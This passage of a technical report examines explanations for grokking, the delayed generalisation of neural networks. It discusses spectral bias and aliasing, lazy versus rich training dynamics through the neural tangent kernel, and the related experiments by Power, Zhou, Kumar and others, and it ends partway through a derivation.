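# Why grokking happens: spectral bias, lazy training, overfitting and adaptive optimisers as explanations

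## What is grokking, and in what sense does practical training fall short of an ideal?

In grokking, a neural network fits its training data early but performs badly on new data for a long time, then becomes good at new data as training continues on the same data. In more familiar cases, performance on new data improves along with performance on the training data, or levels off or worsens once the network has fitted the training set. Practitioners often stop training at that point, and would miss the later improvement in a run that was going to grok.

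A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers (the labels) on a set of training examples. Gradient descent, the basic method, moves the weights at each step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Researchers hold back other examples, called a test set or validation set, to measure generalisation. The delay in grokking is the training time between an improvement in loss or accuracy on the training set and the matching improvement on the test set.

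### The original experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained small networks to complete tables of binary operations, in which every entry has the form a ∘ b = c. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic whose results are whole numbers from 0 to 96. The dividend can take 97 values and the divisor 96, because it can't be zero, so the full table has 9,312 equations. They used a randomly chosen half for training and the other half for validation. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 5 comes just before 6, so the network had to learn any structure the numbers have from the equations alone.

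The network was a tiny transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. It had two layers, a width of 128, four attention heads and about 400,000 weights outside the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the symbols). For this run, Power and colleagues used Adam, an adaptive optimiser, which is a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. They left out weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, to show how late generalisation can begin.

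Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy showed almost no improvement until about step 100,000 and reached the same level only near step 1,000,000. Measured by accuracy, generalisation took about a thousand times as long as fitting the training set. The improvement in validation accuracy took up most of the run, although people often describe it as sudden.

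The length of the delay depended heavily on the share of the table in the training set. Power and colleagues measured this on another table, the 14,400 ways of combining two rearrangements of five objects. With 25 to 30 per cent of the table in training, removing 1 per cent of the training data lengthened the median time to 99 per cent validation accuracy by 40 to 50 per cent. The time to 99 per cent *training* accuracy stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps throughout, and if anything fell as the training set shrank. With plenty of data, the two curves ran close together and there was little delay. On the table for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the step budget, even with 95 per cent of the entries in training. Grokking therefore occurs when there is only just enough data for the network to generalise.

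### Loss and accuracy can tell different stories

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Gradient descent lowers the loss, which measures how far off the answers are. Accuracy can stay flat while the loss changes a lot, then jump when the loss falls far enough for answers to start counting as right.

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, worked out an exact case. They trained a linear model to copy another linear model and counted a prediction as correct when its squared error fell below a threshold ε. With random Gaussian inputs and a large sample, accuracy $A$ then depends on the loss $L$ alone:

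$$A = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2L}}\right)$$

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. Accuracy is below 1 per cent when the loss is 10,000ε, 8 per cent at 100ε, 68 per cent at ε and 95 per cent at ε/4. If the loss falls at a constant exponential rate, it takes as long to fall from 10,000ε to 100ε as from 100ε to ε. The first fall barely shows on the accuracy curve, while the second looks like a sudden jump even though nothing special happens to the model at the threshold.

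*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) shows that whether a neural network appears to grok can depend on how accuracy is defined. One network was trained to reproduce another's outputs. Because such outputs never match exactly, the experimenter has to choose how close an output must be to count as correct. In a single training run, the training and test losses fell together, but accuracy showed dramatic grokking at some tolerances and none at others.

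The delay can also appear in the loss, so grokking is not always an illusion. In a modular addition run, Kumar and colleagues saw training accuracy become perfect after about 2,000 epochs (passes through the training set), when the training loss was roughly 0.06. Test loss did not fall below 0.06 until between epochs 3,000 and 4,000, when test accuracy also rose. In the original division experiment, validation loss increased from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, and a threshold cannot produce that increase. Kumar and colleagues conclude that loss is the measure to study, and that a delay in loss implies a delay in accuracy but not the other way round. Their tolerance example refutes the converse, but they support the implication itself with training runs rather than a proof. A claim about "the delay" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies loss or accuracy.

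### How error shrinks, mode by mode

For squared error, a short derivation offers one answer to why a network learns some things so much later than others. Most of the competing explanations are either based on this derivation or are objections to it.

Write $f(\theta)$ for the list of the network's outputs on its $N$ training examples, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $y$ for the list of labels. The loss is $\tfrac12\|f(\theta)-y\|^2$. Now let the steps of gradient descent become infinitely small, so that the weights follow a smooth path, the gradient flow:

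$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -J^{T}(f-y)$$

The matrix $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, one row per training example. Outputs change only because weights change, so the chain rule brings in $J$ once more:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -JJ^{T}(f-y) = -K(f-y)$$

The matrix $K = JJ^T$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018). Its entry for examples $i$ and $j$ measures how far a training step on example $j$ moves the output on example $i$.

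$K$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so it has $N$ perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that $K$ stretches without turning. Any error $f-y$ is a sum of components along these directions. Each component is a mode; call the size of the $i$-th one $e_i$ and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. As long as $K$ stays constant, the equation splits into $N$ separate ones:

$$\frac{de_i}{dt} = -\lambda_i e_i, \qquad e_i(t) = e_i(0)\,e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

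Each mode shrinks exponentially at its own rate, independently of the others. A mode with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ takes about $4.6/\lambda_i$ units of time to fall to 1 per cent of its starting size, so modes with eigenvalues of 1 and 0.001 take about 4.6 and 4,600 units respectively. A larger learning rate (the size of each step) does not fix this, because the largest eigenvalue limits how big a step can be before training becomes unstable.

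The separation into modes requires $K$ to stay constant. Jacot and colleagues proved that it does in the limit of infinitely wide layers, but in a network of ordinary width $K$ changes as the weights change. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, also write the mode equation for this case, with an eigenvalue that changes over time. However, the eigenvectors also rotate, which mixes the modes, so the separation is a good approximation only while $K$ changes slowly.

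Unequal eigenvalues alone do not give grokking, either. A slow mode holds up the training loss just as it holds up the test loss. On a new input $x$ the output changes according to

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_{i} K(x,x_i)\,\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)$$

so training errors drive all the change, and $K$ determines how much of each correction carries over to $x$. There are two ways for test performance to improve after the training loss is already low. A slow mode may carry little of the training error but a lot of the test error; its small remainder acts for a long time, since its total push over training is $e_i(0)/\lambda_i$, and a small eigenvalue makes that large. Or $K$ itself may change, so that the same kind of training error begins to produce different, better corrections on new inputs.

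In practice the fast modes tend to be the smooth ones. Networks fit the slowly varying parts of a function long before the rapidly varying ones, a tendency called spectral bias or the frequency principle. In the experiments of *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), networks trained on sums of sine waves learned the low frequencies first, even when the higher frequencies had up to ten times the amplitude. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved that for very wide networks each eigenfunction of the NTK converges at its own rate, set by its eigenvalue, and that for inputs spread evenly over a sphere simpler patterns are easier to learn. For functions of one variable, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) gives a learning time proportional to k² for a wave of frequency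 k, so a wave with ten times the frequency takes a hundred times as long to learn.

Spectral bias is only a tendency, though. *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network* (Zhou, Zhang and Xu, 2024) points out that large initial weights can remove it. Large initial weights are also a standard way to make a network grok.

### Lazy and rich training

Whether $K$ changes depends on how far the weights travel. Near the initial weights $\theta_0$, any smooth network is close to its linear approximation:

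$$f(x,\theta) \approx f(x,\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

This is linear in the weights, though it can be a complicated function of the input $x$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)$ acts as a fixed list of features of $x$, and training only adjusts how much each feature counts. Because the features are fixed, $K$ is also fixed, so the mode equation holds in this regime.

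Every network starts out close to its approximation. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) introduced the term lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* for the less expected case in which the network stays close to its approximation until training ends. In the opposite case, called rich training or feature learning, the internal features change to suit the task, and $K$ changes with them.

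Chizat and colleagues also derived a condition for laziness. Suppose the outputs have to move a distance $d$ to match the labels. The weights must then move by roughly $d$ divided by the size of the gradient. Over that stretch the gradient itself changes by an amount proportional to the network's second derivative. Training is lazy when this change is small relative to the gradient, that is, when

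$$d \times \frac{\text{size of the second derivative}}{(\text{size of the gradient})^2} \ll 1$$

Kumar and colleagues list four changes that push a network in this direction:

- **Greater width.** With the usual scalings, each weight has to move less when there are more of them. The scaling matters here: if the output is a plain average over the neurons, even an infinitely wide network need not be lazy.
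- **A larger output scale**, the factor that multiplies the network's output. Doubling it doubles both the gradient and the second derivative, so the ratio in the condition halves.
- **Larger initial weights.** In a network of q layers whose output scales with its weights, multiplying all the initial weights by c multiplies the output by c to the power q, so this is a large output scale by another route.
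- **Smaller labels.** Fitting an output to labels one tenth the size is the same problem as fitting ten times the output to the original labels.

The argument about scale depends on the initial output staying moderate, since otherwise $d$ grows too. Kumar and colleagues therefore subtract the network's initial output before scaling up the rest.

Lazy training is convenient for theorists but usually hurts performance. When Chizat and colleagues pushed image-recognition networks towards the lazy regime, the networks got worse at the task. In a smaller artificial problem, a lazy network reached nearly zero training loss without finding the features that had generated the data. A network that has not yet grokked is in the same state, with low training loss and poor generalisation.

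### The ideal, and two ways to miss it

Jiang and colleagues call training "ideal" when a network learns features immediately and evenly across all relevant modes, with no delay from a poor starting point or from the optimiser. They argue that practical training falls short of this ideal because it favours some modes over others and starts learning features late. They cite Zhou and colleagues for the uneven learning and Kumar and colleagues for the late start, and say that both groups trace grokking to spectral bias combined with a long period in the lazy regime.

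That synthesis is their own. Zhou and colleagues state that their account needs no transition from lazy to rich training, and that the preference for low frequencies is enough in two of their three examples.

Training can also meet one half of the ideal without the other. Evenness concerns the spread of the eigenvalues of $K$, and prompt feature learning concerns whether $K$ changes. Jiang and colleagues test their view with preconditioned gradient descent, which uses the curvature of the loss to rescale each step so that the modes shrink at more equal rates. It can do this without changing the features. A small output scale brings feature learning forward but does not guarantee equal rates. An experiment that corrects one departure from the ideal may therefore provide little evidence about the other.

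The ideal itself is also open to some doubt. Its definition depends on which modes are "relevant", and nobody knows before training which modes will matter on new data. When the labels contain noise, learning the high frequencies slowly protects the model, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. They also concede that their approach leaves out the size of the training set, which in the original experiments changed the delay from barely noticeable to enormous.

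### The competing explanations

This report concentrates on four explanations. Zhou and colleagues attribute grokking to uneven rates of learning, in which the network fits misleading frequencies in a sparse training sample before it learns the ones that matter on test data. Kumar and colleagues attribute it to prolonged lazy training, in which the network first fits the training set with its initial features and changes them only later. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute it to a mismatch in how training and test loss vary with the weight norm (the overall size of the weights), so that a network with large weights overfits quickly and generalises only once weight decay has shrunk them. Thilak and colleagues attribute it to adaptive optimisers, under which the last layer's weights grow until an instability moves the network to a different region of weight space, often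 just before test accuracy improves.

In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) started from 241 articles, kept 45 and sorted the proposed explanations into eleven mechanisms. Those not yet mentioned include competition between sub-networks inside the same network, a drift towards simpler solutions, and rounding errors in computing the loss. Bertolotti and Cazzola conclude that no single mechanism explains everything and that several may operate at different stages of one run. This is reasonable, but it may be too generous, since some of the proposals contradict each other. For instance, the survey lists three papers that find weight decay necessary for generalisation and eight that find it unnecessary. Counting papers won't settle the question, but the headline run of Power and colleagues generalised without weight decay, so it cannot be necessary everywhere. It is harder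 to establish whether weight decay ends the delay in the many runs that do use it.

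## Can learning some frequencies before others delay generalisation?

Spectral bias usually helps a network generalise, because the network learns slowly varying patterns first and most functions people want it to learn vary slowly. Zhou and colleagues describe a case where this bias delays generalisation. A training sample that is too small or too uneven can appear to contain slow patterns that the true function lacks. The network fits these false patterns first, so its test loss rises. The loss falls only when the network learns the faster pattern in the true function.

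### How a sample can contain a false frequency

The function sin 6x completes six waves as x goes from −π to π, while sin x completes one.

| x | 0 | π/7 | π/4 | 2π/5 | 4π/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin x | 0 | 0.434 | 0.707 | 0.951 | 0.588 |
| sin 6x | 0 | 0.434 | −1 | 0.951 | 0.588 |

The two waves agree exactly at four of these five points. Someone who saw only those four would have no reason to prefer sin 6x to sin x, but the point at π/4 separates them. This effect, in which a fast wave looks like a slower one on a limited sample, is called aliasing. Solving sin 6x = sin x shows that the two waves agree only when x is a multiple of 2π/5 or an odd multiple of π/7, which gives 13 points from −π to π.

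Even spacing protects against this problem if there are enough points. On n evenly spaced points covering one full period, waves of two different frequencies can match at every point only if the sum or difference of their frequencies is a multiple of n. With five points, frequencies 1 and 6 can therefore match. With 65 points, the lowest other frequency that can match sin 6x is 59, and a network that learns low frequencies first will learn sin 6x long before it reaches 59.

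To find false frequencies in uneven data, Zhou and colleagues use the nonuniform discrete Fourier transform. For inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it is

$$F(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, e^{-ikx_i}$$

The i next to k in the exponent is the square root of −1. The formula multiplies each label by a wave of frequency k and averages the results. If the labels rise and fall with that wave, the products add up; otherwise they mostly cancel. When the labels come from sin 6x and the wave is sin x, the products cancel on an evenly spread sample. But where the two curves cross, the product equals sin² x, which is never negative, so crossing points cannot cancel one another. A sample with many crossing points therefore has a peak at frequency 1, even though sin 6x has no peak there.

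Zhou and colleagues apply the same formula to the network's outputs, separately on training and test points, to see which frequencies the network has fitted at each stage. A full transform takes too much computation when inputs have many coordinates, so in those cases they measure frequency along a single direction, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) did for images in *Frequency Principle*.

### The sine experiment

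Zhou and colleagues trained a network to fit sin 6x. From 10,000 evenly spaced candidates, they picked the 20 points where sin x is closest to sin 6x and the 10 where sin 3x is closest. Because sin x and sin 6x cross only 13 times on the sampled interval, some of the first 20 points must be near-duplicates. They added 35 points selected uniformly, for a training set of 65. The test set was 1,000 evenly spaced points. The network had four hidden layers and started from ordinary, small initial weights. They trained it with Adam at a very low learning rate, without explicit regularisation.

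At first the network's output was almost zero everywhere. After 2,000 epochs it looked like sin x, and by epoch 35,000 it fitted sin 6x. The training loss fell early on while the test loss rose. The spectra are consistent with this. The network first matched the low-frequency peak in the training data, which gave its output on the test points a slow wave that the target does not have. This wave later faded on the test points, but the peak remained on the training points because the network had by then learned sin 6x, which itself produces that peak when sampled at those points.

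Zhou and colleagues ran two controls that changed the training sample. In the first, they kept the 30 chosen points but raised the total to 1,000, so that the chosen points made up 3 per cent of the sample instead of 46 per cent. In the second, they kept the total at 65 but spaced the points evenly. The gap between training and test loss disappeared in both. So 65 points are enough if they are well placed, and the 30 chosen points do little harm when there are many others. The curves are averages over ten runs. The contrast between 65 and 1,000 unevenly spaced points also appeared with two other common types of neuron.

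### A model with two frequencies

A simple model explains why the false wave appears and then disappears. In *Linear Frequency Principle Model to Understand the Absence of Overfitting*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021) assign each frequency k a fixed learning rate γ(k), which falls as k rises. The error sampled at the training points drives the learning. For a very wide two-layer network with one input, they derive a γ that combines terms in 1/k² and 1/k⁴. Such a network would learn frequency 1 between 36 and 1,296 times as fast as frequency 6.

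Now keep only those two frequencies and write the output as a sin x + b sin 6x. Both numbers start at 0, and the right answer is a = 0, b = 1. Let r be the correlation between the two waves on the training points: 0 on an even sample, 1 on a sample that cannot tell them apart. If the waves have equal average size on the sample, then up to a constant factor

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\gamma_1\,[\,a - r(1-b)\,], \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -\gamma_6\,[\,ra - (1-b)\,]$$

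Since γ₁ is much larger than γ₆, a settles near r before b has moved much. By then the training loss has fallen to 1 − r² times its starting value, and the test loss, measured on even points, has risen to 1 + r² times its starting value. After that, 1 − b shrinks at the slow rate γ₆(1 − r²), and a shrinks back to zero with it.

With r = 0.5, the training loss first falls by a quarter while the test loss rises by a quarter. With r = 0.95, the training loss falls by 90 per cent, the test loss nearly doubles, and the slow phase takes about ten times as long as it would on an even sample. Aliasing can therefore cause a real delay in a model whose features never change. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026) proves more generally that unequal learning rates alone can make the delay arbitrarily long.

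The same equations raise a doubt about the sine experiment. In the slow phase both losses fall by the same factor, so the test loss can remain high after the training loss has become low only if r is close to 1. It does not appear to be close to 1 for Zhou and colleagues' sample. The wave sin x matches the 20 points chosen for it and misses most of the other 45, so a network whose output looks like sin x cannot yet have fitted its training set. They report that the training loss approached zero as the output came to fit sin 6x. They observed a period in which the two losses move in opposite directions, whereas the division run of Power and colleagues had a long plateau after the network had fitted its training set.

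### The parity experiment

The second example is a classification task, so it has an accuracy as well as a loss. An input is a list of ten numbers, each −1 or +1, and the label is their product. There are 1,024 possible inputs. Flipping any one number flips the label, so the function varies as fast as it can. Along the direction in which all ten numbers change together, the function's exact spectrum has size (sin k)¹⁰, which is 1 at the highest frequency, k = π/2, 1/32 at half that frequency, and close to zero at lower frequencies.

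A random part of the table has a less clean spectrum. At k = 0 the transform is the average label. This average is zero over the whole table, because half the labels are +1 and half are −1, but a random sample is usually slightly unbalanced. By the standard formula for sampling without replacement, the typical imbalance is 1/16 when the training set is 0.2 of the table, 1/32 at 0.5 and 1/64 at 0.8. The errors at other low frequencies are similar in size. The spectra that Zhou and colleagues computed for these three shares also show stronger false low frequencies in smaller samples.

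They trained a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden neurons on each share. The smaller the share, the later the test loss fell. In one run with a share of 0.5, the test loss rose while the network fitted the false low frequencies, then fell as those components shrank and the spectrum approached the true one. The test loss never reached zero, but the sign of the output eventually became correct for every test input.

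This is closer to grokking than the sine run is, but the frequency account explains less of it. Xu and colleagues had earlier used the same argument to explain why a network trained on 200 of the 1,024 inputs in the same task generalised poorly, which they attributed to aliasing. In Zhang and colleagues' parity run, a network reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training data but 38 per cent on test data, which is worse than guessing. A network that has fitted a smooth function could score below 50 per cent because it gives a test input much the same answer as the nearest training inputs, and any that differ from it in only one position have the opposite label.

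Under Zhang and colleagues' model, such a failure should also last. Training in the model ends at the function that fits the training data with the least high-frequency content, with each frequency weighted by 1/γ(k). Once a mixture of slow waves fits every training example, no error remains to push the network towards the true function. This can happen in the parity task, but in the sine experiment the slow wave leaves plenty of error.

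A network that learns low frequencies first can thus generalise late or never, and the order of learning does not determine which. Zhou and colleagues say that their network went on to learn the high frequencies, but they don't explain why it moved away from the low-frequency fit. The runs differ in depth, type of neuron and probably the amount of training data. Any of these might affect the outcome, as might a change in the network's features.

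### Does the account need lazy training?

That possibility bears on whether the frequency account depends on lazy training, as Jiang and colleagues say, or can do without it, as Zhou and colleagues say of the sine and parity examples. (The third example of Zhou and colleagues, on images of handwritten digits, uses large initial weights, and there they report that high frequencies come first.)

Jiang and colleagues group this account with that of Kumar and colleagues, but the two give different causes for the delay. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to a sample that misrepresents the function, while Kumar and colleagues attribute it to initial features that suit the task badly, which can happen even when the sample is fair. The first account therefore suggests using a better-spaced sample of the same size, and the second suggests reducing the output scale. Jiang and colleagues do not try to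 distinguish between the two. Their grokking experiments cover modular addition, polynomial regression and handwritten digits, but neither the sine nor the parity task, so their results provide little evidence about aliasing.

Zhou and colleagues' statement is weaker than it may sound, because they did not track their networks' features or NTK. They know what their argument requires, but not what happened inside the networks. The two-frequency model supports their statement on the sine task, since that model needs no change in features. On parity, the fixed-rate model predicts failure, but the network succeeded.

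### Changing the sample and changing the frequencies

The two controls in the sine experiment show that the sample matters, but not that frequency is the reason. A sample with 30 points bunched around a few crossings also leaves wider gaps elsewhere, and a network may do badly in wide gaps whatever order it learns frequencies in. One way to separate the two explanations would be to choose points where sin 6x agrees with a much faster wave, such as sin 20x. The sample would still be uneven, but the true frequency would be the slower one, so the early rise in test loss should vanish if the frequency account is right. Zhou and colleagues report no such run, and their spectra are only observations made alongside the losses.

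Another way is to change the learning rates instead of the data. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, did this for a related phenomenon, epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again during training. They argue that different parts of a model are learned at different speeds and begin to overfit noise at different times. In a linear model with one fast and one slow feature, they increased the step size for the slow feature so that both reached their best point at the same time, and the rise in test error disappeared. Adjusting the step sizes of individual layers also removed the rise in two image-recognition networks.

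The rise in test loss in Zhou and colleagues' runs looks much like that hump, with a false frequency in place of noisy labels. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) likewise places the peak when a model overfits its fast features and hasn't yet learned the slow ones. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) treats grokking and double descent as one process, in which a slow pattern that generalises well eventually replaces a faster one that generalises badly. Changing only the predictive power of the patterns moves its simple model from one phenomenon to the other. If that is right, it matters less whether the sine run counts as grokking. But successfully removing double descent still doesn't test aliasing.

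Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct later test of the sampling half of the explanation in *Grokking Explained*. They built artificial data with four classes, each made of two equally distant subclasses, and removed examples of some subclasses from the training set only. In one example with 2,000 training points, a thinned subclass would have 84 examples and a full one 416. The network generalised late when they kept a small fraction of a subclass, and never generalised well when they removed it entirely. With severe thinning, the delay appeared even in training sets of 4,000 and 5,000 examples. They therefore attribute the delay to the mismatch between training and test data, and regard small samples as one way of producing that mismatch.

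This agrees with Zhou and colleagues that a misleading sample can delay generalisation, but Carvalho and colleagues did not measure frequencies. They also multiplied all the initial weights by 8 and used weight decay, a combination that Liu and colleagues had already used to induce grokking. Carvalho and colleagues kept these settings fixed across their comparisons, so the sampling does affect the delay, but perhaps only in a network already prone to it.

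### How far the account reaches

Frequency is easy to define for a function of one variable, but with many inputs, a spectrum along one direction may miss what happens in the others. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) measured how image classifiers vary along straight paths between pictures. During training, the learned function became smoother between pictures of the same class and less smooth between pictures of different classes. A single spectrum would hide one of these trends. They also added label noise of a chosen frequency to the training data and tracked when the network fitted it. A version of this method could plant a false frequency, which would test the aliasing account better than measuring more spectra.

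Zhou and colleagues concede that their mechanism may not apply to the modular arithmetic tasks in which Power and colleagues discovered grokking. The network receives the numbers only as arbitrary symbols, so the input has no slow or fast variation for it to learn first.

*Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has since provided strong evidence on this point. The researchers took the addition table modulo 97 and randomly shuffled the names of its rows, columns and answers, which destroys any smooth pattern in the numerical order. Across ten such shuffles, the network memorised its training data and later generalised in all 30 runs, with a median final accuracy of 100 per cent on held-out entries. Another 24 control runs used tables that look just as irregular but have no underlying addition. In these, the network fitted the training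 entries but ended below 0.14 per cent accuracy on the rest, where guessing would give about 1 per cent.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) finds that each network that has learned modular addition relies on a few key frequencies, which differ from one random seed to the next. These frequencies belong to a representation that the network builds during training, so a preference for slow variation in the raw input cannot explain why that representation takes so long to form.

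## Can a network delay generalisation by keeping its initial features too long?

A network that learns modular addition has to build its own representation of the numbers. Until then, it can use only the features that its random initial weights provide. Kumar and colleagues argue that this reliance on initial features causes the delay in grokking.

They give three conditions for this to happen. The initial features must suit the task badly, since a network with good features generalises at once. The training set must be large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but small enough that the network can fit it without generalising. And training must start in the lazy regime, so that the features change late. The main evidence comes from a network trained on a small regression problem by plain gradient descent without weight decay, a setting in which almost everything can be calculated.

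### A task that suits the initial features badly

Each input x is a list of D random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/D. The label is

$$y(x) = \tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2$$

where β is a fixed direction that the network has to discover. The network has N neurons, with weight vectors $w_1$ to $w_N$:

$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(w_i\cdot x), \qquad \phi(h) = h + \frac{\epsilon}{2}h^2$$

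Here α is the output scale, and ε sets how curved each neuron's response is. At ε = 0 the network could compute only linear functions, which are useless for this task. Training changes only the $w_i$, because Kumar and colleagues fix the weights of the output layer at 1. (They found the same behaviour when they trained that layer too.)

Two averages over the neurons describe the whole network:

$$\bar w = \frac1N\sum_i w_i, \qquad M = \frac1N\sum_i w_iw_i^{T}, \qquad f(x) = \alpha\,\bar w\cdot x + \frac{\alpha\epsilon}{2}\,x^{T}Mx$$

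The mean weight $\bar w$ determines the linear part of the output. The second moment M determines the quadratic part and records the directions in which the weights are large. In a wide network with random initial weights, $\bar w$ is close to zero and M is close to the identity matrix, so no direction stands out. The NTK is then, apart from a constant factor,

$$K(x,x') = x\cdot x' + \epsilon^2(x\cdot x')^2$$

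Over the whole distribution of inputs, the linear functions are eigenfunctions of this kernel with eigenvalue 1/D. Nearly all quadratic functions have eigenvalue 2ε²/D². With D = 100 and ε = 0.25, the two eigenvalues are 0.01 and 0.0000125, so while training stays lazy, a linear component of the error shrinks 800 times as fast as a quadratic one.

There is one exception among the quadratic functions. The squared length |x|² has eigenvalue ε²(1 + 2/D)/D, about 0.00064 in this example, and the target contains some of it. But in 100 dimensions |x|² is almost the same for every input, so a network that has learned this component knows roughly the average label and nothing about β. (The paper's main text prints 2ε/D² for the other quadratic functions, and its appendix leaves out the ε² for |x|². The values here follow from the appendix's derivation.)

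A small eigenvalue also means that the initial kernel needs a lot of data. By Kumar and colleagues' rule of thumb, the number of examples is about one divided by the eigenvalue, or 80,000 here. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it may be too high for data without noise. A function with linear and quadratic parts in 100 inputs has 5,150 coefficients, so a kernel method run to convergence could find them all from about that many examples, whatever the value of ε. A network that can change its features needs far fewer examples than either estimate, because it only has to find the 100 numbers in β. Theory for related networks suggests that the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to D, which would mean hundreds here. If the training set has more examples than that but fewer than the kernel needs, the network has to learn features to generalise, so it will generalise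 late if its features change late.

### Why the test loss first rises

Because the inputs are Gaussian, the test error splits exactly into three parts:

$$L = \frac14\left(\frac{|\beta|^2}{D}-\frac{\alpha\epsilon}{D}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,M\right)^2 + \frac{1}{2D^2}\left\|\alpha\epsilon M-\beta\beta^{T}\right\|_F^2 + \frac{\alpha^2}{D}|\bar w|^2$$

Tr M is the sum of M's diagonal entries, and the double bars with subscript F mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The first part is large when the weights have the wrong overall size, the second when they point in the wrong directions, and the third when the output contains a linear function. All three are zero when $\bar w = 0$ and $M = \beta\beta^T/(\alpha\epsilon)$. The weight vectors then all lie along β, some in opposite directions, and average to zero.

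The inputs x and −x always have the same label, so the target has no linear trend over the whole distribution, but a small random sample has accidental ones. With D examples or fewer, a linear function can normally fit every label exactly. Since the initial kernel strongly favours linear functions, the network fits these accidental trends first. As it does, $\bar w$ grows, the training loss falls and the test loss rises. In the run that Kumar and colleagues decomposed in this way, the weights began to line up with β after about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs. The linear part then shrank and the test loss fell.

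This is close to the sine experiment of Zhou and colleagues, where the network first fitted a low-frequency wave that was present only in the sample. In the model with fixed learning rates, the slow mode keeps its original rate throughout, but here the network recovers by changing its features. The NTK contains the term $\epsilon^2(x\cdot x')\,x^TMx'$, so the network learns quadratic functions of the β direction slowly at first, then faster as M grows along β.

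### Changing the conditions one at a time

The result depended on the amount of data. With 50 training examples, the network never generalised, and the error from the linear part remained. With 120, it grokked as that error rose and then fell. With 500, training and test loss fell together, and the linear part stayed small throughout. More data weakens the accidental linear trends, so on this point the account is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' view that the sample matters.

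Kumar and colleagues varied the network's output scale, α, and divided the learning rate by α² to keep the early speed of training the same across the sweep. Increasing α made training lazier and lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss, while a small enough α removed the delay. At very large α, the network stayed close to its linear approximation and didn't generalise at all, so its final test loss was poor.

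**The initial features.** A smaller ε gave a longer delay, while at large ε the test loss fell almost immediately. The final test loss was *lower* in the networks with the worse starting features. Kumar and colleagues explain this by the size of the weight change that a badly aligned task requires. Near the lazy limit, the squared distance that the weights travel is roughly

$$|w-w_0|^2 \approx y^{T}K^{-1}y$$

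where y is the list of training labels. A component of the labels that lies in a mode with 800 times smaller an eigenvalue needs 800 times the squared distance, or 28 times the distance. Over such a distance the linear approximation is likely to fail, which means that the features change.

The sweep of ε doesn't isolate the effect of alignment. Poor alignment slows the initial fit but also pushes the network out of the lazy regime, so two of the three conditions conflict. A smaller ε also changes the solution, because M has to be proportionally larger. In another test, the researchers kept ε fixed and added a small part of the final solution to the initial weights, and the early rise in test loss disappeared. This supports the claim about alignment, although the change also gave the network part of the solution.

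To compare tasks of any kind, they use kernel alignment:

$$A = \frac{y^{T}Ky}{\|K\|_F\,\|y\|^2}$$

The alignment is high when the labels lie along directions that the NTK learns quickly. If the labels form an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, it equals $\lambda / \|K\|_F$. In the example with D = 100, the alignment is about 0.1 for a linear target and about 0.000125 for a typical quadratic one.

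The formula also shows how to make a network grok without changing the output scale or ε. Kumar and colleagues took random Gaussian inputs, computed the initial NTK, ranked its eigenvectors by eigenvalue, largest first, and used one of them as the labels. With the 1st eigenvector, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised. For a given eigenvector, enough extra data removed the delay. The account predicts this order of outcomes, but I doubt that alignment is the only difference between the tasks, since a label pattern that is hard for the initial kernel may also be hard for a network that learns features.

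Alignment is more useful for describing the start of training than for tracking its progress. It rose steadily in Kumar and colleagues' polynomial runs, but *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports both steady rises and more irregular changes in other networks that grokked.

### Why output scale and initial weight scale act alike

Liu and colleagues made networks grok by enlarging their initial weights, and they attributed the effect to the weight norm. Kumar and colleagues reply that large initial weights matter because they make training lazy, and that a large output scale does this equally well.

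For a two-layer network whose output grows with the square of its weights, a short calculation shows how close the two are. Write the weights as θ = σu, where σ is the initial weight scale and u starts from the same random values in every run. The scaled output is then

$$\alpha f(\sigma u) = \alpha\sigma^2 f(u)$$

and gradient flow on θ becomes

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}$$

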